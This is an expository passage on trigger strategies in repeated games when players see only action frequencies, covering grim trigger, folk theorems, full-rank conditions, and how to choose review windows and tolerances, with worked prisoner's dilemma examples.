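# Trigger strategies when players see only action frequencies: windows, tolerances and folk theorems

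## What the players see and why an ordinary trigger fails

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice in every period, and each can base today's action on what happened earlier. Economists use these games to model lasting relationships, such as collusion among firms and informal agreements inside organisations, in which people keep their word because breaking it would hurt them later. The simplest way to model that later harm is a trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until specified evidence of a deviation appears, then punishes, either for a set time or forever.

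Textbook trigger strategies assume that every player sees every action. In many relationships, players see only the frequency of each action, or of an unreliable record of it, over a stretch of periods. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of anti-doping enforcement. The authorities cannot observe whether an athlete competes clean, and each biological measurement is noisy, so they follow the athlete's readings over time and impose sanctions when the accumulated evidence makes clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely. Punishment based on such evidence can miss a cheat or fall on somebody who did nothing wrong.

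### Cooperation when everyone sees everything

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In a single play, both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 each from mutual cooperation. The one-period game that the players repeat is called the stage game.

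Repetition does not sustain cooperation if the players know when the game will end. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, works through the argument with the same payoffs. No punishment can follow the last period, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Models of cooperation usually avoid this by letting the game go on indefinitely, which represents a relationship that nobody knows the end date of.

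Discounting gives an endless stream of payoffs a finite value. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's, so a payoff t periods away counts δ^t times as much as the same payoff today. A stream x₀, x₁, x₂, … is then worth (1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …). The factor 1 − δ puts this total on the same scale as the payoffs in the table, so a player who gets 2 in every period has a total of 2. The continuation payoff is the value of play from a later period on, calculated in the same way starting at that period.

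A strategy in a repeated game specifies an action for every possible history of play. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that nobody expects to reach. A threat is a plan for a history that the players hope to avoid, so this stricter condition is needed to rule out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

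Grim trigger is the harshest of the standard plans. Each player cooperates in the first period and goes on cooperating as long as both have always cooperated. After any defection by either of them, both defect forever. A player who complies gets 2. A player who defects today gets 3 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth

(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 = 3 − 2δ.

Defection brings no gain if 3 − 2δ ≤ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2. A player who waits before defecting faces the same comparison later. Once the punishment has begun, a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1 and does not change later play, so each player prefers to carry out the threat and the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

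The trigger must respond to a defection by either player. Slantchev also examines a naive version in which each player punishes only the other's defections. Suppose player 2 has just defected. Player 1 now starts to punish, but player 2's plan still calls for cooperation in the next period, since player 1 has not yet defected. Following the plan gives player 2 a payoff of 0 and then 1 forever, a discounted average of δ. Defecting straight away gives 1, so player 2 does better by departing from the plan. The naive plan is a Nash equilibrium for patient players, but it is not subgame perfect.

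In games like this, checking one departure at a time is enough to rule out profitable series of departures. LSE's lecture notes *Repeated Games* prove this by working backwards through a profitable series. Undoing the last departure either removes the gain, in which case that departure was profitable by itself, or leaves a shorter profitable series, and the step can be repeated. The proof also covers endless series because discounting makes gains far enough in the future too small to matter.

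### What the folk theorem promises

Threats can sustain many outcomes besides permanent cooperation. By the folk theorem, players who see each other's actions and are patient enough can sustain in equilibrium any combination of average payoffs that the stage game can produce, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on that player.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minimum is 1. A player who always defects gets at least 1, and no player can get more than that against an opponent who always defects. Both players can do better than 1 even if their payoffs are unequal. If they agree that player 1 will defect alone in every fourth period and that both will cooperate in the other three, their long-run averages are 2.25 and 1.5, and patient players can sustain that too. Each player's average can approach but not reach 2.5, because the other player must get more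 than 1. Slantchev gives the range for each player as anything above 1 up to 3, but that upper limit is too high, since a player who averaged 3 would leave the other with 0.

An early version of the folk theorem, by James Friedman, uses only the threat of returning forever to an equilibrium of the stage game, so it covers only payoffs that beat that equilibrium for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma this restriction rules out nothing that the general theorem covers, since mutual defection already holds both players to their minimum. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the general subgame perfect version for players who discount the future. They needed no further condition for two players, but for three or more they assumed that the set of payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. This lets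 the group reward those who carried out a punishment without also rewarding its target. Without that assumption the theorem can fail. In their example, three players always receive identical payoffs and the minimum is 0, yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4, however patient they are.

The discount factor that counts as "patient enough" depends on the game and on the target. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ < 1/2, but many others, including grim trigger, exist at δ = 1/2. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will choose, which Slantchev finds troubling. The usual focus on an efficient, symmetric equilibrium is a convention that doesn't follow from the theory.

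### Three ways to be left with frequencies

Monitoring is perfect when players observe every action, and imperfect when they see only signals that depend on actions without revealing them for certain. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, divides imperfect monitoring into public and private. Monitoring is public if all players see the same signal, as when firms choose how much to produce and then observe a single market price, which also depends on random demand. It is private if each player sees a separate signal, as when each firm sets a price and observes only its own sales. Public signals are much easier to work with because the players always agree on what the evidence is.

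Even with public signals, subgame perfection is hard to apply when actions are hidden. Each player knows things about the past that the other does not, so no later point in the game can be treated as a fresh game with a commonly known history. The usual substitute is perfect public equilibrium, in which each player's plan depends only on the public record and the plans are best replies to each other after every possible public record.

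Players can end up with nothing but frequencies for quite different reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

Recording errors can make cooperation appear as defection, or the reverse. A single entry is then weak evidence, and only a run of entries can distinguish an unlucky honest player from a cheat.

Another difficulty arises when the agreed action is itself random. Suppose a player has agreed to a mixed action, which means choosing by chance with fixed probabilities, such as cooperating with probability 0.8. Everyone may see that the player defected today, but the agreement allows that, so the evidence of a deviation lies in how often the player defects. Capitaine and colleagues point out that the one exception is an action with zero probability under the agreement, which exposes the deviator at once. The difficulty also disappears if the players follow a coin toss that both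 can see, because each then knows what the other should have done.

With aggregation, players receive only totals, such as the number of defections in each block of ten periods, even if the actions are definite and the records accurate. Such a block is called a window, and L is its length. Aggregation hides the timing and order of events within a window and delays the news, but it does not create doubt about whether somebody defected.

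These conditions can occur together, and discussions of "noisy" monitoring easily conflate them. They differ in whether the players need a tolerance, which is how far the count may stray from the agreed frequency before punishment begins. Recording errors and random agreements make a tolerance necessary, but aggregation alone does not.

### An exact count needs no allowance

Suppose both players have agreed to cooperate in every period and an accurate total arrives at the end of each window. Players must also learn their payoffs only then, because payoffs seen each period would reveal the other player's actions. For example, a player who saw a payoff of 0 in the third period would know immediately that the other had defected.

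Under these conditions the right rule is grim trigger applied to the total. If the count contains any defection, both players defect forever from the next window on. If both players comply, the count contains no defections and punishment never starts, while a single defection among fifty actions triggers it as surely as fifty would. A pooled total for both players would also work, because the punishment falls on both and nobody has to know who defected.

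What the window changes is the temptation. Once a player has defected in a window, punishment is certain at its end, and further defections in the same window add nothing to it. Each one still earns 3 instead of 2. A player who defects at all will therefore go on defecting until the window closes, and the best moment to begin is the first period, which gives the longest run of extra payoffs. This deviator gets 3 for L periods and 1 from then on, worth

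(1 − δ^L) × 3 + δ^L × 1 = 3 − 2δ^L.

Cooperation survives if this is at most 2, so the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1/2. With L = 1 this is the familiar threshold δ ≥ 1/2, but the players need δ ≥ 0.933 with L = 10 and δ ≥ 0.986 with L = 50.

Defection is less attractive when it starts late in the window. A player gains nothing by defecting only in the last m periods if δ^m ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9 and L = 10, defecting for the last six periods lowers the player's payoff, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53. Defecting for the last seven raises it, and defecting for all ten raises it most, to about 2.30 against 2 for compliance. Testing the agreement against only one isolated defection would wrongly suggest that it is safe, because a player with δ = 0.9 who defected in the first period and then cooperated until the window closed would get only about 1.75.

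An error-free count is thus equivalent to ordinary grim trigger played by less patient people, because one can treat each window as a single long period with the same payoffs and a discount factor of δ^L. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) generalize this observation in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. They separate three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter lag before accumulated information is reported. These changes have equivalent effects under perfect monitoring but not under imperfect monitoring, so δ^L can simply replace δ only when the records are accurate.

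Delay alone does not rule out the folk theorem either, even when its length is unpredictable. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) extend the theorem to players who receive information about each other after random lags. In one of their models, each signal may never arrive but is almost perfect if it does.

### One bad record

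Now suppose the public record can be wrong. It shows a defection with probability 0.1 when a player cooperates and with probability 0.5 when a player defects. Errors are independent across periods and between players, and the records appear every period without delay.

Payoffs could again reveal the other player's action. In the standard solution, which Wolitzky explains, the payoff table lists averages, and the payoff a player actually receives depends only on that player's own action and the public record. In this example, a cooperator could receive 2.5 when the other player's record is good and lose 2.5 when it is bad. Against a cooperating partner that averages 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 2, and against a defector it averages 0, as the table requires. A player who defects would receive 3.5 when the other player's record is good and lose 1.5 when it is bad. Players then learn nothing from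 their payoffs beyond what the record already shows.

Under grim trigger, both players defect forever after the first bad record. For simplicity, assume at first that only one player's record counts. Even if both players cooperate faithfully, that record is bad with probability 0.1 in each period, so the average wait for the first bad record is 1/0.1 = 10 periods. The chance that cooperation lasts 50 periods is 0.9^50, about half of one per cent. If both players' records count, at least one is bad with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 in each period, and the average wait falls to a little over five periods.

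The threat does still deter. Defecting raises the chance of a bad record from 0.1 to 0.5, and a player whose record is under scrutiny finds defection unprofitable once δ is at least 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The trouble is what the players get for behaving well. Write v for the value of starting in the cooperative phase. Then

v = (1 − δ) × 2 + δ × (0.9v + 0.1 × 1),

which gives v = 1 + (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.9δ). At δ = 0.8 this is 1.71. At δ = 0.9 it is 1.53, and at δ = 0.99 only 1.09, hardly more than the 1 the players would get with no agreement at all. Patience, which makes ordinary grim trigger work, makes this version worse. Wolitzky derives the same pattern in a similar partnership game. Cooperation breaks down with a fixed probability each period, so the cooperative phase lasts a limited time on average, while more patient players put more weight on the endless punishment that follows. As δ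 approaches 1, the value of the agreement falls to the punishment payoff.

A false alarm, or Type I error, is a punishment triggered even though everyone followed the agreement. A missed detection, or Type II error, is a deviation that passes the test. Detection delay is the number of periods between a deviation and the punishment it triggers. Under the single-record trigger, a lone defection goes undetected half the time, but if a player keeps defecting, the first bad record takes only two periods on average to appear. The trigger is also certain to produce a false alarm eventually if everyone keeps following the agreement.

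Grouping records into windows does not help if the rule still has zero tolerance. A cooperating player has a 65 per cent chance of at least one bad record in a window of ten periods, and over 99 per cent in a window of fifty. The number of bad records is more useful for telling cooperators from defectors. Over ten periods a cooperating player averages one bad record and a defecting player five; over fifty periods the averages are five and twenty-five. A cutoff between these averages can spare most cooperating players and catch most persistent defectors, but it delays punishment.

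Capitaine and colleagues calculate how detection delays and false alarms raise the discount factor players need. They study agreed random actions with permanent punishment after a failed test, which produces the same two kinds of error. With perfect monitoring, the discount factor must be at least (best one-period payoff − target payoff)/(best one-period payoff − punishment payoff). In the prisoner's dilemma that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), the 1/2 of grim trigger. With testing, the discount factor is raised to the power of the longest expected detection time, just as the window raised it to the power L, and the threshold rises with γ, an upper limit on the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. For the payoffs used here, the new threshold is 1/2 + γ. If detection takes ten periods and γ is 0.05, players need δ^10 ≥ 0.55, or δ ≥ 0.942, compared with 0.933 for an exact count over the same ten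 periods. The equilibrium is only approximate, because a small enough deviation may go undetected and bring a small gain.

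## Checking that the counts can reveal a deviation and who made it

Counting over more periods reduces the effect of chance, but this helps only if a deviation changes what the players count. Suppose the record in the running example showed a defection with probability 0.1 whatever the player did. A cooperator and a defector would both average five recorded defections in fifty periods, and counting for ten thousand periods wouldn't help tell them apart. So before choosing a window or a tolerance, the players need to check that each deviation changes the distribution of the records.

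The example as it stands passes this check:

| Player's action | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Defect** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) uses a general condition of this kind, called individual full rank. With the other players' actions held fixed, the condition concerns a matrix with a row for each action open to player i and a column for each public signal. Each entry is the probability of that signal given that action. Player i has individual full rank if no row is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. The rank of the matrix then equals the number of i's actions. Neither row of the table is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the condition holds.

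With more than two actions, individual full rank requires more than that the rows differ. Suppose a player could also slack, which produces a bad record with probability 0.3. That row would be (0.7, 0.3), halfway between the other two. A player who had agreed to slack could instead toss a fair coin each period to choose between cooperating and defecting, and bad records would be just as likely. Deviations from an agreement to cooperate would still be detectable, because slacking and defecting both make bad records more common. Individual full rank is therefore more than some agreements need, but it guarantees that suitable rewards and punishments can enforce any action.

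Wolitzky explains where the guarantee comes from. The players attach a continuation payoff to each signal, and if the rows are independent, they can always find continuation payoffs that leave player i indifferent among all actions. The running example has only one quantity to find, the gap g between the continuation payoffs after a good and a bad record. Defecting gains 1 today and raises the chance of a bad record by 0.4, so the player is indifferent when

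δ × 0.4 × g = (1 − δ) × 1,

which gives g = 2.5(1 − δ)/δ, or about 0.28 at δ = 0.9. A larger gap makes cooperation strictly better.

A record can have full rank and still be nearly useless. If defection raised the chance of a bad record only from 0.1 to 0.11, the rows would still be independent, but the gap would have to be forty times as large. At δ = 0.9 it would be about 11, while the game's payoffs run from 0 to 3. Only much more patient players could use such a record.

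### One count each, or one for the group

Individual full rank concerns one player at a time. When either of two players might have deviated, it also matters whether the counts show which one did. The table below gives the average number of bad records over fifty periods in the running example, first with a separate count for each player and then with a single total.

| | Player 1's count | Player 2's count | Group total |
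|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| **Only player 2 defects** | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Each defects half the time** | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The separate counts distinguish all four cases. The total shows that somebody defected, but a total of 30 is equally consistent with either player defecting. Lengthening the window doesn't help, because if both players are supposed to cooperate throughout, defections by player 1 change the total exactly as much as the same number by player 2.

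Pairwise full rank rules this out. The condition applies to the matrix formed by stacking player i's matrix on top of player j's, with both built around the same agreed actions. This stacked matrix can never have full row rank, because both halves describe what happens when nobody deviates. Its rank is at most the number of i's actions plus the number of j's actions, minus 1, and pairwise full rank holds if it reaches that maximum. Then no deviation by player i produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by player j.

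For two players with two actions each, the maximum is 3. Since the rank of a matrix can't exceed its number of columns, the players need at least three distinct signals. Separate records provide four in each period:

| | Both good | Only 1's bad | Only 2's bad | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
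| **Player 2 defects** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The stacked matrix contains the "both cooperate" row twice and each of the others once. The three different rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 3 and pairwise full rank holds.

Now replace the pair of records with the number of bad records in the period, which merges the two middle columns:

| | No bad records | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
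| **Both cooperate** | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Player 2 defects** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The total still takes three values, but the last two rows are now identical and the rank drops to 2. Each player still has individual full rank, so the players can detect a defection but can't tell who defected.

### Moving payoff instead of destroying it

A pooled total was enough when the records were exact, because the punishment fell on both players and never happened if both complied. With noisy records, false alarms happen, and each one reduces the players' payoffs by an amount that depends on whether they can identify a suspect.

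Suppose first that they can't, so each punishment lowers both continuation payoffs by the same amount, x. Let π be the chance of a punishment in a given period if both players cooperate, and π′ the chance if one of them defects. To cancel the gain of 1 from defecting, the players need δ(π′ − π)x = 1 − δ. With v again standing for the value of the cooperative phase,

v = (1 − δ) × 2 + δ(v − πx),

and substituting for x gives

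v = 2 − π/(π′ − π).

The discount factor has dropped out because more patient players need only smaller punishments but give more weight to the future payoff that a punishment destroys, and the two effects cancel. If any bad record can set off a punishment, then π = 0.19 and π′ = 0.55, and each player gets about 1.47. If only two bad records in the same period can set one off, then π = 0.01 and π′ = 0.05, and each player gets 1.75. Both payoffs assume that the players are patient enough for the required punishment to be available, and more patience beyond that brings them no closer to 2. Wolitzky finds the same in a similar partnership game, where the loss depends only on how informative the signal is.

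If each player has a separate record, no payoff has to be destroyed. In the simplest version, also Wolitzky's, the players openly pay each other money at the end of each period. In the running example, a player with a bad record would pay the other 2.5. Defecting raises the chance of having to pay by 0.4, so it adds 1 to the expected payment, which exactly offsets the gain from defecting. A player who cooperates pays 0.25 per period on average and receives 0.25 if the other also cooperates, so both end up with the full 2. Refusing to pay leads to mutual defection forever. A refusal saves 2.5 once and loses 1 in every later period, so paying is worthwhile if δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

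The same scheme fails with a group total. If player 1 had to pay player 2 whenever the total was high, player 1 would have a reason to cooperate, but player 2 would have an added reason to defect, because defecting would make the payment more likely.

Players without money can transfer continuation payoff by changing who cooperates later. After a bad record for player 1, player 1 might cooperate for a while as player 2 defects, so that they get 0 and 3 per period instead of 2 and 2. Each such period lowers player 1's payoff by 2 and the pair's total by 1. Lowering player 1's payoff by 2 through mutual defection would take two periods and lower the pair's total by 4.

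Even that remaining loss becomes negligible if the players are patient and aim slightly below the maximum. If they aim for 1.95 each at δ = 0.99, a bad record for player 1 requires shifting only about 0.025 of continuation payoff from player 1 to player 2, which leaves them with roughly 1.925 and 1.975. This is feasible because the game allows player 2 to get up to about 2.04 when player 1 gets 1.925. As δ rises, the required transfer shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ, and the players can aim closer to 2.

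The proof of the 1994 theorem relies on a geometric version of this argument. The target payoffs form a region with a smooth, curved edge. A one-for-one transfer from a point on that edge moves along the tangent and so leaves the region, but only slightly, because a smooth curve departs from its tangent by roughly the square of the distance moved. The current period's payoff is better than the target, which gives the players some slack. That slack shrinks only in proportion to 1 − δ, so it more than covers the gap when δ is close enough to 1.

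### The folk theorem with public signals

Levine and colleagues prove the theorem for games in which all players see the same imperfect signal. The version with the widest reach makes these assumptions:

- The feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minimum the others could force form a set with as many dimensions as there are players.
- Every combination of definite actions has individual full rank for every player.
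- For every pair of players, at least one combination of actions, possibly mixed, has pairwise full rank.

For every combination of payoffs in the interior of that set, there is then a discount factor below 1 above which players can obtain those payoffs in a perfect public equilibrium. The running example with separate records meets all the assumptions, so the theorem covers payoffs of 1.99 for each player. It doesn't cover exactly 2 each, because that combination lies on the edge of the set.

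The weaker version uses the same threat as Friedman's early theorem, a return to an equilibrium of the stage game (a static equilibrium), and has the same limit on the payoffs it covers. It does not require every combination of definite actions to have individual full rank. The stronger theorem needs this condition because holding a player to the minimum may require the others to take actions they would rather avoid, and someone has to check that they do. In a static equilibrium, each player is already choosing the best action available, so the threat needs no monitoring.

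Another variant replaces pairwise full rank with a weaker condition, pairwise identifiability, which allows a single player's own actions to be confused with one another. It requires only that the rank of the stacked matrix equal the sum of the ranks of its two halves, minus 1. In the example with slacking, slacking looks the same in the coarse record as a coin toss between the other two actions, so individual full rank fails. But if each player had a separate record, player 1's slacking could still be told apart from player 2's. If every combination of definite actions is pairwise identifiable, the static-equilibrium version of the theorem holds. Songzi Du noticed an error in the original proof of one lemma behind this variant, and Levine and colleagues supplied a new proof of the unchanged lemma in an *Erratum*.

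These conditions matter when somebody can choose what the group sees. In *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) study firms that agree to share reports of their security breaches. Disclosure helps the other firms but can damage the disclosing firm's reputation and share price, so each firm would prefer to keep quiet while the others report. In their simplest example, each disclosing firm bears a fixed cost and gives every other firm a fixed benefit. Every firm is then better off when all disclose than when none do if the benefit exceeds the cost divided by the number of other firms. Nobody can verify that a firm has reported everything, so Naghizadeh and Liu add a public rating system that assesses the firms' reports, with some error, and show that the 1994 theorem then applies. An industry-wide tally of reported breaches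 would be much less useful, since any member could be responsible for a low tally.

### A partnership that patience cannot rescue

In *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) constructed a game in which patient players stay well short of efficiency. Two partners choose their efforts, a₁ and a₂, without seeing each other's choice. Their venture succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, or for certain if the sum exceeds 1. Each partner receives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus qa² for an effort of a, where q is a constant. After each period, both learn only whether the venture succeeded.

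A partner who considers only their own payoff in the current period chooses effort a = 1/(2q), where the burden of slightly more effort equals that partner's gain from it. Because this choice ignores the other partner's gain, it is half the best equal effort, which is 1/q when q is at least 2.

To sustain more than the selfish effort, the partners must make failure costly. Suppose both put in effort e, somewhere between the selfish level and 1/2. At the margin, effort costs each of them 2qe − 1 more than it earns today, and the drop in continuation payoff after a failure has to make up the difference. Failures happen with probability 1 − 2e even if both keep their word. At best, a success returns the partners to the same favourable position, so the calculation runs as it did for the group total, and each partner gets

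(2e − qe²) − (1 − 2e)(2qe − 1).

The first bracketed expression is the one-period payoff, and the product after it is the average loss from punishing failures. The discount factor cancels again. The formula gives the following results for q = 2.8, the value Radner and colleagues use in their diagram.

| Effort by each partner | Chance of success | One-period payoff | Payoff after the cost of punishments |
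|---|---|---|---|
| **0.18 (selfish)** | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| **0.36 (efficient)** | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| **0.50 (success certain)** | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Trying to maintain the efficient effort would leave the partners worse off than having no agreement, because failures are common and each one must lower their payoffs. The final payoff is U-shaped in e, so it is highest at one end of the range. For q between 2 and 3, that end is e = 1/2, where each partner gets 1 − q/4. Radner and colleagues prove that the average of the two partners' payoffs can't exceed this in any equilibrium, for any discount factor below 1, even if their efforts and payoffs are unequal. When q is between about 2.79 and 3, every efficient division that leaves neither partner with a negative payoff gives a higher average than this bound, so unequal agreements can't reach efficiency either.

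Sufficiently patient partners can reach the bound with an ordinary grim trigger. Each puts in effort 1/2 until the first failure, and after that both make the selfish effort forever. They work harder than is efficient because success is certain when both put in 1/2, so a failure can only mean that somebody shirked. At q = 2.8, this works for δ above about 0.98.

The game fails the rank condition at every agreed combination of efforts because it has only two outcomes. Cutting effort by 0.1 lowers the chance of success by 0.1, whichever partner does it. Even if each partner could choose between just two effort levels, pairwise full rank would require a rank of 3, and a matrix with two columns can't have a rank above 2.

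Radner and colleagues point out that the difficulty disappears if only one side is hard to monitor, as when a principal whose conduct is visible hires an agent whose effort is hidden. Someone whose effort is hidden must get more than the target payoff after good outcomes to balance the punishments after bad ones. The principal can give up some payoff to fund this reward for the agent. But if both partners' efforts are hidden, both must get more than their targets at the same time, which is impossible if the targets are already efficient.

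They also find a discontinuity at δ = 1. Partners who don't discount the future can reach every efficient division that both prefer to the selfish outcome, while payoffs for partners with δ just below 1 remain under the bound. The bound applies when partners learn each result as it happens, and releasing results in blocks can reduce the loss.

### When a group total can still identify someone

The number of bad records in the running example takes three values, so the argument about too few outcomes doesn't rule out pairwise full rank. Pairwise full rank fails when both players are supposed to cooperate, but the theorem requires it at only one combination of actions for each pair of players. The number of bad records satisfies it when one player is supposed to cooperate and the other to defect. If the cooperator deviates, both defect and two bad records become more common, whereas if the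 defector deviates, both cooperate and bad records become rarer.

Players can make use of this while cooperating nearly all the time. Suppose they agree that player 1 will defect at random with probability 0.05 and player 2 will always cooperate. A defection by player 2 now sometimes coincides with one by player 1, which makes two bad records slightly more likely than if player 1 were the one breaking the agreement:

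| | No bad records | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 always defects** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Player 2 always defects** | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The rows are no longer identical, and the stacked matrix has rank 3. By the 1994 theorem, sufficiently patient players who see only this total can each get a payoff as close to 2 as they like. Punishing both players whenever two bad records coincide gives each only 1.75.

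Levine and colleagues draw the same lesson from earlier cartel models, in which firms see only a market price and punish everybody when it is low. The blog post *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005) quotes their conclusion that such equilibria are inefficient only because the firms all behave alike, and that even slightly asymmetric behaviour restores the folk theorem. They attribute the Radner–Myerson–Maskin result instead to having few outcomes relative to the number of actions.

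For a real agreement, the argument that the group total can still identify a defector looks fragile to me, because the evidence about who defected is a difference of one percentage point. A defector would have to continue for roughly 2,000 periods before that difference reached twice the standard error of the observed frequency. With separate records, fifty periods are usually enough.

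## Choosing the window length and the tolerance

Once the players have records that respond to defection, they must decide how many to collect before judging them and how many bad ones to allow. Both choices matter because false alarms reduce payoffs. To measure this loss, suppose each player has a separate record, and a player who fails the test loses P payoff units while nobody else gains. One unit is what a player gains by defecting once. How the players deliver the penalty, for example through a spell of mutual defection, is a separate choice.

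### Judging each record by itself

With a one-period window, a player pays P after every bad record. If honest play fails the test with probability α and a deviation fails it with probability b, the calculation used earlier for punishments that hit both players gives the smallest possible loss per period, however patient the players are:

gain × α/(b − α).

In the running example, this loss is 1 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The penalty has to be 2.5, so a cooperating player averages 1.75 instead of 2. To reduce the loss, the players need a test with a smaller ratio α/(b − α), which they can get by pooling records.

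### Pooling twenty periods

The players now count each player's bad records over 20 periods and penalise anyone with c or more. Nobody sees the count until the window ends, because a player who could watch it would defect whenever doing so looked safe. We ignore discounting inside the window for now.

| Cutoff c | False alarm rate | Penalty that deters one defection | Penalty that deters constant defection | Penalty that deters both | Loss per period |
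|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.323 | 8.8 | 29.6 | about 30 | 0.48 |
| **4** | 0.133 | 13.9 | 23.1 | about 23 | 0.15 |
| **5** | 0.043 | 31.3 | 21.0 | about 31 | 0.07 |
| **6** | 0.011 | 94.0 | 20.7 | about 94 | 0.05 |

For example, in the row for c = 5, the false alarm rate is the binomial probability that at least five of 20 records are bad when each is bad with probability 0.1.

A single defection affects the outcome only if the other 19 records include exactly four bad ones, which happens with probability 0.080. In that case, the defection raises the chance of a fifth bad record by 0.4. The chance of failing therefore rises by 0.4 × 0.080 = 0.032, and the penalty must be at least 1/0.032, or about 31.

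A player who defects throughout gains 20 and raises the chance of failing from 0.043 to 0.994. To deter that, the penalty must be at least 20/0.951, or about 21. The players need the larger of the two penalties, 31.3. An honest player incurs it in 4.3 per cent of windows, so the loss per period is 0.043 × 31.3/20, or about 0.07.

Checking these two deviations is enough. Since nobody sees the count early and discounting is left out, only the number of defections matters, and each adds the same gain. As defections increase, the chance of failing rises slowly at first, because one more bad record rarely takes the count to the cutoff, then faster, then slowly again once failure is almost certain. The added risk per defection is therefore lowest at either one defection or twenty. At c = 5 and a penalty of 31.3, for example, ten defections gain 10 but add about 23 to the expected penalty.

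The hardest deviation to deter changes as the tolerance widens. At c = 3, it is constant defection, because honest players already fail the test so often that defecting constantly raises the probability of failure by only 0.68. At c = 6, constant defection almost always fails the test, and the hardest deviation to deter is a single defection, which changes the result in only about one window in a hundred.

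A wider tolerance wastes less because the false alarm rate falls faster than the penalty grows. Between c = 5 and c = 6, the rate falls to about a quarter while the penalty triples. But the players may not be able to impose the larger penalty. A player can lose no more than the advantage of continued cooperation over mutual defection, which is at most 1 unit per period, or 1/(1 − δ) units in total. This limit is 20 units at δ = 0.95, 50 at δ = 0.98 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Every penalty in the second-to-last column exceeds 20 units.

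Discounting inside the window raises the requirement further, because a player who defects early gets the gain well before the penalty. If only one player's record counts and the threat is mutual defection forever, then with this discounting included, cutoffs of 3, 4, 5 and 6 require δ of roughly 0.985, 0.973, 0.980 and 0.992. The strictest cutoff, 3, requires more patience than 4 or 5 because its false alarms remove much of the value of cooperation, so the players have less to lose.

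The losses roughly double if one failed count punishes both players. Each player is then also punished for the other's false alarms, and a defection raises the chance of punishment slightly less because the other player's count might have failed anyway. The loss per period rises to 0.33 at c = 4, 0.14 at c = 5 and 0.11 at c = 6. At c = 3 it exceeds 1, which leaves the players worse off than without an agreement.

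### How long to wait

A longer window can give the same loss with a smaller penalty. If the players pool 40 periods and penalise eight or more bad records, the loss is again about 0.05, but the penalty needs to be only 47, not 94. However, the penalty also comes later, so a player has more time to defect before it arrives.

The next table shows how these effects trade off when δ = 0.99, accounting for discounting within the window. For each window length, it lists the cutoff that wastes the least among those whose penalty the players can impose.

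| Window length | Cutoff | Loss per period |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.25 |
| **10** | 4 | 0.075 |
| **20** | 5 | 0.074 |
| **30** | 7 | 0.059 |
| **40** | 8 | 0.060 |
| **60** | 10 | 0.079 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten periods of window length, and windows of 30 and 40 periods do about equally well. No cutoff works for windows longer than 68 periods, because δ^L falls below 1/2 and even an exact count could not deter constant defection.

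Under a review strategy, players check the accumulated record at the end of each window and then restart or punish. More patient players can wait longer for a review, so the best window grows with patience (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2025, *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*). It should be of the order of 1/(1 − δ) periods, which makes it about ten times as long at δ = 0.999 as at δ = 0.99, though the exact length depends on the game.

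Their argument for the cutoff uses the same calculation as the single-defection column. In a window of T periods, one record decides the result with probability proportional to 1/√T, and this probability falls quickly as the cutoff moves away from the honest average. The largest available penalty grows in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). A single defection therefore stays unprofitable only if the cutoff is within about √(−log(1 − δ)) standard deviations of the average, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, this distance grows very slowly, from 2.1 at δ = 0.99 to 3.0 at δ = 0.9999.

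Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, proved that when one party hires another whose effort is hard to observe, and both are patient enough, they can come as close as they like to efficient behaviour that both prefer to a one-period equilibrium.

### Random variation grows with the square root

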